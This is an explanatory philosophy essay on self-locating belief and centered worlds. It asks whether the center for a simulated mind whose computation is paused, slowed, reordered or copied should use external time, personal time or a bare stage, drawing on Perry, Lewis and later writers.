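# The time of a mind whose computation is paused, reordered or run at varying speeds

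## What is a center, and why is its time in doubt?

A self-locating belief is a belief about one's own position in the world, such as "I am the one who is late" or "it is now noon". Philosophers commonly model these beliefs with centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world (a complete way things could be) with a marked position inside it, called the center. Most writers take a center to consist of a subject and a time.

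For a person with a body, the time is usually just what an accurate clock in the same room would show. The time would be harder to determine for a mind that ran on a computer. An operator can pause a program halfway and resume it next year. The program can also run slowly or take turns with others on one machine, and in some thought experiments the later parts of a mental life come into being before the earlier ones. Whether a computer could run a mind at all is disputed, but suppose that it could, and that the mind thinks "it is now noon". The center that models this thought needs a time, and there is more than one candidate.

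### What a complete description leaves out

The usual starting point is a story from Perry (1979), *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry once followed a trail of sugar along a supermarket floor, up the aisle on one side of a tall counter and back down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his cart.

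Perry's behavior changed, so presumably his beliefs did too, but it is surprisingly hard to say how. He had believed from the outset that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Adding the belief "John Perry is making a mess" doesn't explain the change, because it would stop him only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Nor is it enough for the belief to be about the right person. Perry imagines seeing a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the counter, failing to recognize himself, and thinking "he is making a mess". That thought is true and is about John Perry, but it would only make him push the cart faster. Every other customer could hold all of these impersonal beliefs without checking their own cart.

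"Now" is similarly hard to replace. In Perry's second example, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. Perry strengthens the case by supposing that the professor, who studies such words, has written "My meeting starts now" on the board and has believed for hours that the sentence is true for him at noon. When noon arrives, that belief still gives him no reason to move. Perry finds it plausible that "I" and "now" together could replace similar words ("that is Gilmore Lake" might mean "what I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake"). But he sees no way to eliminate either in favor of the other, which is a first reason to expect a center to have two ingredients.

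Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gave an extreme version of the argument, about two gods. Both know exactly which possible world they inhabit, so they know every proposition that is true there, where a proposition is something true or false of a whole world. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. A god who found out would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) classes this as an argument from ignorance, in which one stipulates that someone has all the knowledge of one kind, finds something he still doesn't know, and concludes that there is another kind of knowledge.

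One objection is that the gods' description of their world was never complete. Perhaps, beyond all the facts about mountains and manna, there is a further fact about which individual is which, and each god lacks that fact. Schwarz describes an account like this in connection with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On this account, a god who knows the underlying identity of whoever lives on the tallest mountain must also know whether it is his own. Lewis anticipated the objection. He replied that even if there is a second world, just like the first except that the gods have traded places, and the god knows he is not in it, there are still two mountains in his own world where he might be living. This reply works if a god can know all the facts about identity without knowing which of them concern him, but the account Schwarz describes denies that this is possible.

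This dispute matters little for the question of time, because both sides use centers. According to *Stalnaker on self-location II*, Stalnaker agrees that a set of worlds alone cannot fully capture what someone believes, and he too adds an agent and a time to each world.

### Why a center contains a time

Lewis credits the device to W. V. Quine, who considered a cat fleeing from a dog and wanting to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat on a roof and another very like it in a dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants those worlds or fears them. Quine suggested marking a point in space and time within each world. The cat then wants the centered worlds whose marked point lies in a cat safely on a roof, and fears those whose point lies in a cat that the dog has caught. Lewis specifies the point as the center of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. He also proposed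 marking an inhabitant of the world instead of a point, in case two cats could occupy the same place at the same time. His official theory is stated in terms of properties that a subject ascribes to himself, such as being on a roof, but he shows how to translate between such properties and classes of centered worlds. Ninan (2013), in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, describes possible worlds as ways the universe might be and centered worlds as ways an individual might be.

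A center that marked only a person, who lives for decades, would leave too much open, as Lewis's insomniac shows. The man lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978 without keeping track of the hours, and wonders what time it is. He knows well enough what sort of world he lives in and which person in it he is, and he even knows that he spends that whole night awake and wondering about the time. If a center held only a person, he would have nothing left to wonder about. Lewis concludes that brief slices of the man do the wondering. The slice at 3:49 a.m. can know everything relevant about the man and still not know that it is the slice at 3:49. Such a short-lived part of a subject is called a stage. A theorist who prefers not to talk of stages can get much the same effect by pairing the person with a time.

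Wants and feelings can also depend on the time. While writing the paper, Lewis was busy with graduate admissions, and he looked forward to thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" the next Wednesday. His relief on Wednesday would be about being located after the end of admissions. He had known all week that he lived in a world where admissions ended that day, so the relief would not be about what kind of world it was.

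Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, quotes Stalnaker's version of the usual formula, on which the center is "a designated time and person". Liao reports that most philosophers who use the formula have in mind a person who persists through the years and a moment of external time, which is the time of the surrounding world as shared clocks measure it. Liao argues that this reading fails for time travelers and that Lewis himself did not hold it. An alternative would use personal time, an ordering taken from the subject's own life.

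Getting the time right matters because people also assign probabilities to centers. Lewis remarks that decision theory, the theory of how beliefs and desires jointly govern action, hardly changes when centered worlds replace worlds. An agent spreads probability over the centers it might occupy and acts accordingly. The insomniac who thinks it equally likely to be three or four o'clock gives equal probability to two centers in a single world, which he can do only because it is clear what the possible centers are.

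### State, step, run and schedule

It is easiest to see how a computer might unsettle this by picturing a clerk with a rulebook and a stack of paper. Each sheet carries some figures and a note of which rule comes next. The clerk reads the top sheet, applies the rule, writes the result on a fresh sheet, and continues from there. Each sheet records a state, which is the complete condition of the computation at one point. Moving from one sheet to the next is a step. The state and the rulebook are all that is needed to continue, so if the clerk goes home at five, a colleague can pick up the top sheet in the morning and get the same figures.

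A run is one physical execution of a computation. If a second clerk in another town starts from a copy of the first sheet, there are two runs of the same computation. A schedule assigns the steps of a run to external times and places. For example, one step might happen at 4:58 in the front office and the next at 9:03 the following day. The rulebook determines which sheet follows which, but not when the clerk works on them. Unless somebody writes the time of day on the sheets, they are the same as they would be if the work had not stopped overnight.

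Suppose the figures describe a human brain and body and the room around them in great detail, and a machine does the clerk's work. Some of the simulation's variables will track model time, the number of seconds that have passed in the simulated room. Each step advances model time by much less than a thought takes. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers of his fiction, Greg Egan estimates that computing a simulated person's state ten seconds ahead would almost certainly take thousands of intermediate states.

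*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) describes what irregular schedules would be like for simulated people, called Copies. In the opening chapter, a Copy's model brain runs seventeen times slower than a real one. When the man it was copied from speaks to it, the Copy hears a brief squeak and has to wait for a slowed replay, four octaves lower. It learns from a note that he waited a while after the scan before waking it, and it considers having itself suspended until faster processors arrive. People outside can easily say what the clock shows at each point in the story, but it is less obvious what the Copy should mean by "now".

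### Counting to ten

A simpler example makes the cases easier to compare. A simulated subject counts aloud from one to ten, one count per second of model time. The run starts at 12:00:00 by both the external clock and the clock in the simulated room, so the subject says "one" when the simulated clock shows 12:00:01. No outside signal reaches the subject during the count. The table gives the external times of four of the ten counts under six schedules.

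| Schedule | What happens | "one" | "five" | "six" | "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | The machine keeps pace with outside clocks | 12:00:01 | 12:00:05 | 12:00:06 | 12:00:10 |
| Paused | An operator saves the state after "five" and resumes an hour later | 12:00:01 | 12:00:05 | 13:00:06 | 13:00:10 |
| Slow | The machine runs a thousand times slower, and "ten" comes after 10,000 seconds | 12:16:40 | 13:23:20 | 13:40:00 | 14:46:40 |
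| Interleaved | The machine alternates, second by second, between this subject and another | 12:00:01 | 12:00:09 | 12:00:11 | 12:00:19 |
| Reordered | The states for "six" to "ten" arise before those for "one" to "five" | 12:00:06 | 12:00:10 | 12:00:01 | 12:00:05 |
| Scattered | The ten states arise on unconnected machines | any time | any time | any time | any time |

Under the first four schedules the machine works out each state from the one before, and only the timing differs. The reordered schedule takes more for granted. It specifies when the states arise and leaves open how a machine could come by the state for "six" without first working through the earlier counts, which Egan concedes is almost certainly impossible by ordinary means. The scattered schedule drops even the connection between one machine and the next, and a skeptic may well deny that it contains a single subject who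 counts to ten. (For simplicity it has just one state per count.)

By stipulation, the subject is in the same state when it says "six" under every schedule, with a memory of having just said "five" and a simulated clock showing 12:00:06. So if it thinks "it is now six seconds past noon" under one schedule, it thinks so under all of them. Under the steady schedule, the thought agrees with every clock. Under the paused schedule, it agrees with the only clock in the simulated room, where six seconds have gone by, but the clocks outside show 13:00:06. The subject may therefore seem simply wrong, like Rip Van Winkle in Perry's telling, who woke after twenty years with his old beliefs unadjusted and took himself to be a young man. But Rip was mistaken about the world he woke up in, whereas the subject is still in the simulated room.

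On the slow machine, a thought that normally takes half a second takes more than eight minutes, so even someone who insists on external time has to say which of those minutes is "now". Under the reordered schedule, the subject remembers saying "five" although the state in which it says "five" is still nine seconds in the future by outside clocks.

Lewis's insomniac didn't know what time it was and could have found out by looking at a clock. Someone who studies the table already knows every external time and every reading of the simulated clock, but still has to decide which time the subject's center contains when the subject thinks "now".

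## How can a subject have a time of its own?

The most detailed account of a subject's own time is in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976). Lewis wanted to show that some science-fiction stories about time travel are consistent, and he started from an apparent contradiction in all of them. A traveler spends an hour in his machine and gets out a century later, so his departure and arrival are both an hour apart and a century apart.

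Lewis keeps one dimension of time, external time, and adds a second way of numbering the stages of a time traveler's life, which he calls personal time. He sets aside the alternative that time has two dimensions, so that two events can be close along one and distant along the other, because it doesn't fit time travel stories. Someone who revisits his childhood wants to find his playmates there, and if time had two dimensions he would still be some distance from them along the second.

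### From the wristwatch to the whole life

Personal time is roughly what the traveler's wristwatch measures, but watches can go wrong. Lewis remarks that his own watch often disagreed with external time, though he was not a time traveler. A badly regulated watch measures neither external time nor personal time. The clock in a simulated room may also fail to measure the subject's personal time, since a programmer could make it run at double speed without changing the rest of the subject's life.

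Lewis therefore defines personal time functionally, by the role it plays. When we arrange an ordinary person's stages by external time, they show familiar regularities: infancy comes before old age, memories accumulate, food digests and hair grows. If someone leaves for ancient Egypt at forty and dies there at seventy, arranging his stages by external time breaks these regularities, because his gray hairs and his memories of the modern world come thousands of years before his birth. His personal time is whichever numbering of the same stages restores the regularities.

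Lewis claims that there is "one way only" to make this assignment, apart from the choice of a zero point. Let *p*(*s*) be the number of hours that the correct assignment gives to a stage *s*. Adding five to every number moves the zero point but leaves every interval unchanged. Doubling every number would mean that a meal that took four hours to digest now takes eight, which doesn't fit how human digestion works. Reversing the sign of every number would put old age before infancy.

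The argument is only as reliable as the regularities it depends on. *Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel* (2024) points out that coffee and stress can upset a body clock, and discusses two solutions. We could define personal time as whatever a reliable clock would show if it accompanied the person through every stage. Or, as the philosopher Paul Daniels proposes, we could calibrate the person's body against a similar world in which he never time travels. If his beard takes a week to grow by some amount there, the same growth marks a week of personal time when he does travel. Both solutions assume that clocks or beards keep their usual pace during time travel, and the article finds no way to avoid an assumption of this sort.

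Lewis says that personal time "isn't really time", although it plays the part of time in the traveler's life. In *From Time to Time*, Salmon (2017) thinks that this concession would make time travel impossible, because traveling through time means changing one's location in time over a period of time. He compares the traveler to a passenger who lands in Los Angeles and announces "I'm on Asian time". The passenger is at one time and on another, and both are real times. Lewis and Salmon both take the numbering from the traveler's internal processes, so their disagreement doesn't affect how to find it.

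### Distance along the line

Lewis compares a time traveler's life to a mountain railway. A place two miles due east may be nine miles away along the track. Personal time is not a second dimension of time, just as distance along the track is not a fourth dimension of space. The comparison also shows how one event can have two personal times. Suppose the track passes under a trestle after five miles and crosses over it after seven. The trestle is one place with two positions along the track. Similarly, when a traveler meets his younger self, their conversation happens once in external time but has two positions in his personal time.

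In a 1973 letter quoted in Bernstein's *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future*, Lewis adds that there is no such thing as personal time in general, just as there is no distance down the line without a railway. He says each personal time belongs to a particular person, or to something sufficiently like a person, such as a robot.

Lewis holds that mental continuity determines which stages belong on the line. Change from one stage to the next is mostly gradual, many traits last a lifetime, and each stage has its properties because of the stages just before it. He adds this last, causal condition to exclude a counterfeit traveler whom a demon puts together from two people. For a time traveler, "just before" has to mean just before in personal time. The account is then circular, because we need to know which stages are his to work out his personal time, and we need his personal time to work out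 which stages are his.

Lewis removes the circle by defining a person and their personal time together, much as two equations can fix two unknowns when neither equation is enough alone. The definition applies to any collection of stages paired with any assignment of numbers to them. The collection is a person, and the numbers are that person's personal time, if and only if the stages show the right regularities and the right causal continuity relative to those numbers.

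We can apply this test to the subject who counts to ten on the reordered schedule, where "six" to "ten" arise before "one" to "five". If we number the stages by external time, the subject begins by remembering a "five" that hasn't happened yet, then loses most of its memories of the count when it goes from "ten" to "one". If we number them by the count, its memories accumulate in the usual way, so this numbering fits the regularities better. But it passes the whole test only if the state for "six" also depends causally on the state for "five", and the schedule alone doesn't determine whether it does.

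### Order and metric

A numbering of stages gives their order (which stages come before which) and their metric (how far apart they are). Numbering three stages 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 500 puts them in the same order but spaces them differently.

External time can differ from personal time in direction or duration. Bernstein imagines a traveler, Tamika, who goes back one hour in one hour of her personal time, so only the direction differs. Another traveler, Mykaela, goes forward a year in an hour of her personal time, so only the duration differs.

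Salmon expresses both kinds of disagreement with a single rate, the external time covered divided by the personal time elapsed. In ordinary life this rate is 1. Its sign gives the direction of travel and its size gives the speed. A journey that starts at external time *t* and lasts a personal duration *d* at a constant rate *r* ends at *t* + *rd*. Five personal minutes at a rate of 12 take the traveler an hour into the future, and at −12 an hour into the past.

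Suppose for now that the simulated clock gives the counting subject's personal time. Then the rate on the slow schedule is 1,000 seconds of external time per second of personal time. On the reordered schedule, the rate is 1 within each half of the count, but it averages −9 between "five" and "six", because "six" arises nine seconds before "five" in external time and one second after it by the simulated clock.

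Order and metric can each matter a good deal to the person concerned. In *The Metaphysics of Mortals*, Gilmore reports an argument by the philosopher Roy Sorensen about someone who will live forever in external time and whose life unfolds in the normal order. The first half hour of external time contains thirty minutes of his personal time, the next half hour fifteen, the next seven and a half, and so on. These add up to one hour, so Sorensen thinks the person should regard his prospects as no better than imminent death.

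The order of events matters in one of Gilmore's own cases. Maria vanishes when she jumps back in time, and a meteorite kills her later in her life but at a date before the jump. She never exists after the date of her jump. Even so, Gilmore argues that she doesn't die when she jumps, because just beforehand she can still look forward to many years of life.

### Two objections to reading time off a pattern

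Lewis's definition needs a pattern of change, but some things don't change. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, a review marking fifty years of Lewis's paper of the same title, Wasserman (2026) imagines a single electron in an otherwise empty world. The electron could be moving normally into the future or continuously into the past. Either way, its history is one unit of negative charge after another, so the pattern doesn't favor either order.

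In Bernstein's case of DeShawn, the regularities are present but indicate the wrong direction for his personal time. DeShawn is twenty-one when he presses the button on his time machine, and he spends twenty years of personal time traveling back twenty years. The machine makes him a year younger for each year of the trip, so he arrives with the body of a one-year-old. Someone who arranged his stages by external time would see a baby grow into a young man, aging at the same speed and in the same direction as the rest of the world. Yet Bernstein thinks that DeShawn has obviously traveled in time.

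*Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel* replies that the story is underdescribed. Aging is only one of the regularities in a life, and the story leaves open which way others run inside the machine, such as opening a door before walking through it. The article compares the story with that of the film character Benjamin Button, who is born looking old and grows younger until he dies as a baby, but who eats, digests and remembers in the usual direction. Lewis's definition requires a numbering that restores the common regularities, but it has no rule for cases in which they conflict.

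The electron is less of a problem for a theory of minds, since anything that thinks presumably changes. Conflicting regularities seem more relevant, because a simulation's designer could choose which to keep.

### Taking time from causes

Wasserman prefers to define personal time through causation, a suggestion he also finds in Dowe's *The Case for Time Travel*. Most philosophers think that something persists only if its condition at one moment depends causally on its condition at others. On the causal account, personal time is the order and metric that these relations of dependence provide. The lone electron's history looks the same whether it is traveling into the past or is an ordinary electron, but the direction of causation differs. If it is traveling into the past, its state at each moment depends on its states at later moments of external time, rather than on earlier ones as it would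 for an ordinary electron.

J. R. Thorpe, reviewing Wasserman's earlier book, objected that causes bring about change, so the stages of an unchanging electron are not causally related. This seems mistaken, as *Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel* explains. On a counterfactual theory of causation, for instance, one stage causes the next if the next would have been different had the first been different, even if nothing actually changes.

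The causal account also handles the cases of unusual aging fairly well. If DeShawn's wrinkles cause fine lines inside the machine, and the causes come later in external time than their effects, his personal time runs backward and he is a time traveler. In Benjamin Button's case, causes precede their effects, so he isn't a time traveler. Philosophers who deny that people have stages can use a similar idea. *Time Travel for Endurantists* defends the possibility of time travel on their view, and argues that what people call personal time is really a causal order rather than a temporal one.

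Lewis's view is already close to the causal account. His joint definition requires each stage to depend on the ones just before it, so a numbering that ran against the causal order would not satisfy it. The causal account further claims that causation can order the stages without the help of bodily processes such as hair growth and digestion.

Causation can plausibly fix the order of stages in personal time, but it is much harder to derive their durations from it. *Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel* describes a traveler who leaves at ten in the morning and arrives at six the same morning, after fifty-six minutes in the machine. Causal order places the departure before the arrival in personal time, but it doesn't explain why the journey takes fifty-six minutes and not fifty-seven. We can use it to compare the lengths of two intervals only when one contains the other. It therefore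 fails to capture ordinary travel into the future, in which all the causes come before their effects and only the durations are odd.

Wasserman wants causation to supply a metric as well, though he concedes that he has no precise definition of "causal distance". He suggests it is zero when a traveler jumps between two times with no stages in between, but he is less sure about someone who spends decades frozen in ice. Marques (2026), in *Is it Time Travel?*, disagrees about the jump, arguing that a journey must take more than zero personal time because a cause cannot produce its effect instantaneously without a signal faster than light. Marques accepts that Lewis's instantaneous jumps are logically coherent, so the objection rests on physics, whereas Lewis meant his account to cover any possible world.

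Counting the links in the chain is probably not a good way to measure causal distance. A continuous process has no natural number of links. A computation does have distinct steps, but a programmer could double their number by halving the model time that each step covers, and the simulated person would still go through practically the same thoughts. It would be strange if this doubled the length of the person's life.

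A mixed account seems the best available for minds, and *Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel* recommends one that considers both the mental regularities and the causal links between them. The causal links can settle the order, and the regularities can then settle the spacing, though not exactly. Memory alone, for example, is a poor guide to spacing because people form few new memories while asleep, though other activity in the sleeping brain should fill the gap, according to the article.

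### Proper time

Physics has its own notion of a time that belongs to one traveler. In relativity, an object's proper time is the duration that a clock moving with it would measure. (Salmon uses "proper time" as another name for what Lewis calls personal time, but physicists use it only in this narrower sense.)

In the standard illustration, Alice stays on Earth while her twin Bob flies away at close to the speed of light, turns around and comes back. If Bob travels at a steady speed *v* on both legs, and *c* is the speed of light, his proper time is Alice's multiplied by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At four-fifths of the speed of light the factor is 0.6, so, ignoring the time Bob needs to turn around, Alice ages ten years while Bob ages six and his watch advances six years.

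Bob changes direction halfway and Alice doesn't, so he can't equally call her the moving twin and expect her to be the younger one. Marques notes that physicists have observed the effect on a much smaller scale, citing the experiment in which Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world.

Proper time, like personal time, is a length along a path, and for human bodies the two normally agree. But they have different sources. An object's path through space and time fixes its proper time whether or not anything happens to the object on the way, so even the lone electron has a proper time. A path has the same length in both directions, so we cannot tell from its length whether the electron is traveling backward. Proper time thus provides a metric without a direction, which makes it tempting to combine it with the causal account.

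For a simulated subject, this combination would measure the wrong thing. The proper time of a computer on a desk is practically the same as the time on the office clock. On the slow schedule, 9,000 seconds of the machine's proper time pass between "one" and "ten", while the subject goes through changes that normally take nine seconds. If personal time is what restores the familiar regularities, nine seconds of it pass between the two words.

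### Is there a single external time?

Lewis calls external time "time itself" and says little more about it. According to relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time, and none of them is uniquely correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics* explains that distant events therefore lack the unambiguous order that absolute simultaneity would provide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* concludes that one can speak of external time only within a frame of reference, or relative to some state of motion.

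This is awkward for Lewis, who defines time travel as a discrepancy between personal and external time. Bob comes home younger than his twin, Alice, but Wasserman points out that Bob's proper time differs only from Alice's, and there is no special reason to count hers as external time. Lewis could say that time travel happens only in worlds where relativity is false, or that Bob isn't really a time traveler. Wasserman prefers to say that our ordinary talk of time travel doesn't settle whether Bob is one.

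The problem is worse in some spacetimes that relativity allows. Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equations in which someone who travels far enough into the future returns to the past, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* says that external time "loses its grip" there. Bernstein raises a related worry without relying on relativity, by imagining a scientist who accidentally sends everything in the universe except her laboratory 300 years into the future. Bernstein finds it natural to say that the laboratory keeps external time, although it is far smaller than everything that left.

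None of this makes much practical difference to a computer in one building, where the clocks agree closely enough to date each step. It could matter if the steps were far apart. Suppose the state for "five" arises on Earth and the state for "six" arises on the Moon one second later, by clocks that keep Earth's time. Some fast-moving observers would find that "six" came first, and under relativity their order is as valid as the one measured on Earth. But light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon, so no signal could have carried the result of "five" there in time to produce "six". Whenever a signal could have made the trip, all observers agree about which state came first.

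## Should a center use the subject's time or the world's?

A stage of a subject's life can have both an external time and a personal time, so anyone who puts a time into the center has to choose between them. Liao tests each option by looking for two predicaments, or positions someone could be in, that would have the same center under that option. If something is true of the person in one predicament but false in the other, a self-locating belief can be right in one and wrong in the other, so the model needs a separate center for each.

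### One person in two places

Liao's main case adds time travel to Perry's trip to the supermarket. When Young Perry realizes that he is the messy shopper, Old Perry, who has come back from later in his life, is somewhere else. Young Perry's thought "I am making a mess" is true of him and false of Old Perry. But the two are the same person at the same external time, so if a center pairs a person with an external time, they share one center, and the thought can't be true of one and false of the other.

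The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the usual pairing of an individual with a time and treats cases like this as science-fictional exceptions. One could also insist that time travel is impossible. Liao replies that this claim is controversial, and that the case could still be a problem for centers used to model beliefs. That seems right, since a person can wonder whether he is a time traveler even if time travel is impossible.

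Replacing the person with whatever part of him exists at that moment doesn't help. On the philosopher Theodore Sider's widely accepted definition, someone's temporal part at an instant overlaps everything that is part of him at that instant. Perry's temporal part is therefore Young Perry and Old Perry together, and the thought about the mess isn't about this compound. A stage has to be something smaller. Lewis allows for this when he says that a time traveler who talks to himself has two complete stages at one time, in different places.

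Personal time separates the two Perrys, because Old Perry has more memories and less hair. Liao argues that it fails in a world with infinite external time in both directions and a single inhabitant, who feels exactly the same pain at every instant. As with the lone electron, there is no pattern of change by which to number the person's stages. Intuitively this person has many stages, but personal time cannot single out any of them.

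A defender of personal time could use its causal account to order the moments even though nothing changes, but an order alone doesn't identify a moment that has infinitely many others on either side. To call one moment zero and count from there, we would first have to single that moment out. The difficulty also arises in ordinary worlds. Lewis defines personal time as a numbering of stages, and nobody can number the stages unless they are already distinct, so personal time is a poor candidate for what makes them distinct. External time doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the subject's stages.

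### Longer lists, and no list at all

Adding coordinates to the center may not be enough to single out one subject at one moment of its life. Quine's center is a point in space and time, which separates the two Perrys because they stand in different places. Liao's counterexample is a conscious ghost who occupies exactly the same point as Perry but isn't making a mess. A center that lists both the person and the point separates Perry from the ghost, but it can't separate the ghost from its younger self if the ghost travels back in time and occupies the same point.

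These examples follow a general method, which is to find a feature that a proposed center leaves out, then describe two individuals who differ in that feature but match in every listed one. The method works against any list that omits a feature that can vary independently of the listed ones. It would not work against a list that included being red but omitted being colored, since everything red is colored.

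One remedy is to list every independent feature that an individual could have. But Lewis takes a property to be the set of all possible individuals that have it. If features are properties in this sense, the account is circular, because we need the individuals to explain the features and the features to explain the individuals. A theorist with a different view of properties could avoid this problem.

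The other remedy is to treat the difference between one center and another as primitive, with no more basic explanation. A center is then a possible individual. We can still use "Perry at noon" to say which individual we mean, as long as only one fits the description. Liao prefers this remedy and argues that we should expect it to seem mysterious, because even a complete list of someone's features leaves out the special knowledge of who one is.

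That defense seems weaker than the remedy itself. A theorist can tell Lewis's two gods apart by their features, even though neither god knows which of them he is. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) stresses that, for Lewis, self-ascription is the notion that cannot be analyzed, and that ascribing a property to oneself is more than ascribing it to someone who happens to be oneself. One could accept this and still hope to explain what distinguishes one center from another.

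Liao thinks that Lewis took centers as primitive. In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis suggests that a person has a system of beliefs at a time because the person's stage at that time has it. If stages hold the beliefs, and each stage exists at only one time, then a center that specifies the stage doesn't need a separate time coordinate. Liao also points out that Lewis, a very systematic philosopher, never tried to define what distinguishes one stage from another, but this is only weak evidence that he thought no definition was possible. The evidence that he took stages to be believers is much stronger, and it fits what he says about the insomniac, whose brief slices do the wondering.

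Other writers also use stages. Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, compares a person's beliefs to a map with a "you are here" marker. He holds that the marker usually picks out a stage of a composite object rather than a precise point in space and time, and that in unusual cases the object might be scattered. Conitzer (2020) discusses theories on which one "I" and one "now" are metaphysically special, and sets aside versions on which the two are chosen independently, because the chosen "I" might not be alive at the chosen "now". Conitzer instead has in mind a single stage of a living person. Pairs of a subject and a time need a similar restriction, because the subject who counts to ten from noon can be paired with eleven o'clock, even though nobody is in that position.

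### Two runs from one saved state

The candidates for a center are now a subject with an external time, a subject with a personal time, a subject with both, and a bare stage. For most of the schedules in the counting example, the choice doesn't change the number of centers. When a single run produces the ten counts one after another, each count has its own external time and, if the subject has a personal time, its own place in that too. The reordered schedule still gives "five" and "six" different external times.

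On the scattered schedule, the states for "five" and "six" might arise on two machines at the same moment. If they belong to one subject, a center with only an external time can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't distinguish Young Perry from Old Perry. Personal time could separate them, but Lewis's definition assigns it only to stages with the right causal continuity, which stages on unconnected machines lack.

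More ordinary operations, such as running a saved state twice, raise a problem for personal time. Suppose the operator saves the subject's state after "five". The left machine continues the count from that file at one o'clock, and the right machine continues it from the same file at two. Both runs reach "six" with the same memories, and assume for now that both continue the same subject. Each "six" comes six seconds into the subject's personal time, so a center with only a subject and a personal time is the same for both. External time distinguishes them because they happen an hour apart.

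The operator could also start both machines at one o'clock. The same subject then says "six" twice, at the same personal time and at the same external time of 13:00:06, so even a center that includes both times can't distinguish the two utterances. Yet the difference between the runs can matter to the subject. If the operator is about to switch off only the left machine, the thought "I am about to be switched off" is true on the left and false on the right. Liao's recipe predicts such cases, but this one needs no ghosts or time machines. Copying a saved state is routine, so the only doubtful assumption is that a computation can be a mind.

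We could add the machine to the list, but a single computer can host both runs, and then we would have to add something else to tell them apart. The state can't be the center either, because both runs are in the same state when they say "six". Their stages are still separate, because a stage is part of a particular subject's life rather than a condition that can recur.

On Lewis's view, copies that share a state also share their beliefs. He discusses Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes he is David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to belief. Lewis says they would then believe the same thing, though Hume would be right and Heimson wrong. Similarly, if both copies think "I am on the left machine", they think the same thing, but only one is right.

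Merging the two centers would also make it impossible to model a copy's decisions properly. In another of Lewis's examples, an amnesiac knows that he is lost in either Stanford's library, where the way out is down, or the Widener library, where it is up. He knows that both libraries contain a lost amnesiac, so his two possible positions are about 3,000 miles apart in the same world. A model with a single center for both could not represent his uncertainty about which library he is in. We likewise need two centers to model a copy that wonders which machine it is on, and we need them before we can ask how it should divide its credence between them.

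The argument so far has assumed that both runs belong to one subject. In *Pre-fission possibilities*, Schwarz considers someone who will split tonight into two people, one waking on Mars and the other on Venus. On one popular view, a person is a whole that extends through time, so two people exist all along and share their stages until the split. If we apply this view to the copies, a left subject and a right subject share the counts from "one" to "five". A center with a subject and a time can then distinguish the two stages that say "six".

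Unfortunately, it now provides two centers for "five", though there is only one machine and one thought. Schwarz argues that these are not two possibilities for the thinker. If they were, the thinker could sensibly wonder which one obtains, but the only sensible answer is "both". Mark, a reader of Schwarz's post, defends the popular view. He argues that the two people share the stage that does the hoping, so each can hope to be the one who wakes up on Mars, and one of them will be. Schwarz thinks that, unless the person seriously misunderstands the situation, this hope is as incoherent as hoping to be the upper half of one's own body.

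Mark's reply may be consistent, but it makes the number of centers depend on how we count people. Saying that every restart creates a new subject also has a problem, because the subject on the paused schedule would then never get past "five". Counting stages avoids the dispute, because one stage says "five" and two say "six" whether we count one subject, two or three.

The table shows which candidates separate the predicaments in four of the cases, if both copies count as the same subject.

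| Center | Young and Old Perry | Moments of an unchanging pain | "Six" on copies restarted an hour apart | "Six" on copies restarted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and external time | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject and personal time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Subject and both times | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bare stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bare stage does better than the other centers only because we have assumed that different predicaments involve different stages. Taking stages as primitive also leaves much unexplained. Someone who denies that the scattered states amount to a subject will deny that they are stages at all, and the account gives us no way to settle that dispute. Some philosophers reject stages altogether, but they could take a person's possible predicaments as primitive instead.

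### When is "it is noon" true?

A center should distinguish predicaments and, together with its world, determine whether a self-locating belief is true. Suppose that "noon" means noon by the clocks outside the simulation. If the center includes an external time, we can tell from the center alone whether it is noon. If it includes only a personal time, we can't, but the centered world also includes the facts about when each stage occurs. On the paused schedule, we can find the stage six seconds into the subject's personal time and see that it occurs at 13:00:06.

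This procedure works only if there is one such stage. When the operator restarts the copies at one o'clock and two o'clock, there are two, and the belief "it is after half past one" is false at the first copy's stage and true at the second's. Personal time can't determine whether the belief is true because it doesn't specify which stage we are asking about. A bare stage does, so we can check directly when it occurs.

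The time that identifies a center need not be the time that a belief is about. A theorist can identify a center by its personal time and use external time to judge a belief about the date, just as a hospital can identify patients by admission number and still record their ages.

The subject also does not have to know the time that identifies its center, as Lewis's insomniac shows. A subject can be wrong about its own personal time too. Someone who wakes from a long sleep may think an hour has passed when her body has gone through eight.

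A subject whose center contains a personal time can also be wrong about the date. Suppose a time traveler sets out for 1950 but, because of a fault in the machine, arrives in 1920. Her memories are in the right order and her watch runs well, so nothing is wrong with her personal time, but she is mistaken when she thinks "it is 1950".

Choosing between personal and external time for the center doesn't determine whether the paused subject is right to think "it is now six seconds past noon", although personal time may seem to make the thought correct. The thought is true if it is about the clock in the simulated room and false if it is about the clocks outside. The subject might also think "I started counting six seconds ago", which is true if the seconds are seconds of its personal time. All of these thoughts could belong to the same stage, so we have to ask what the subject means by them.

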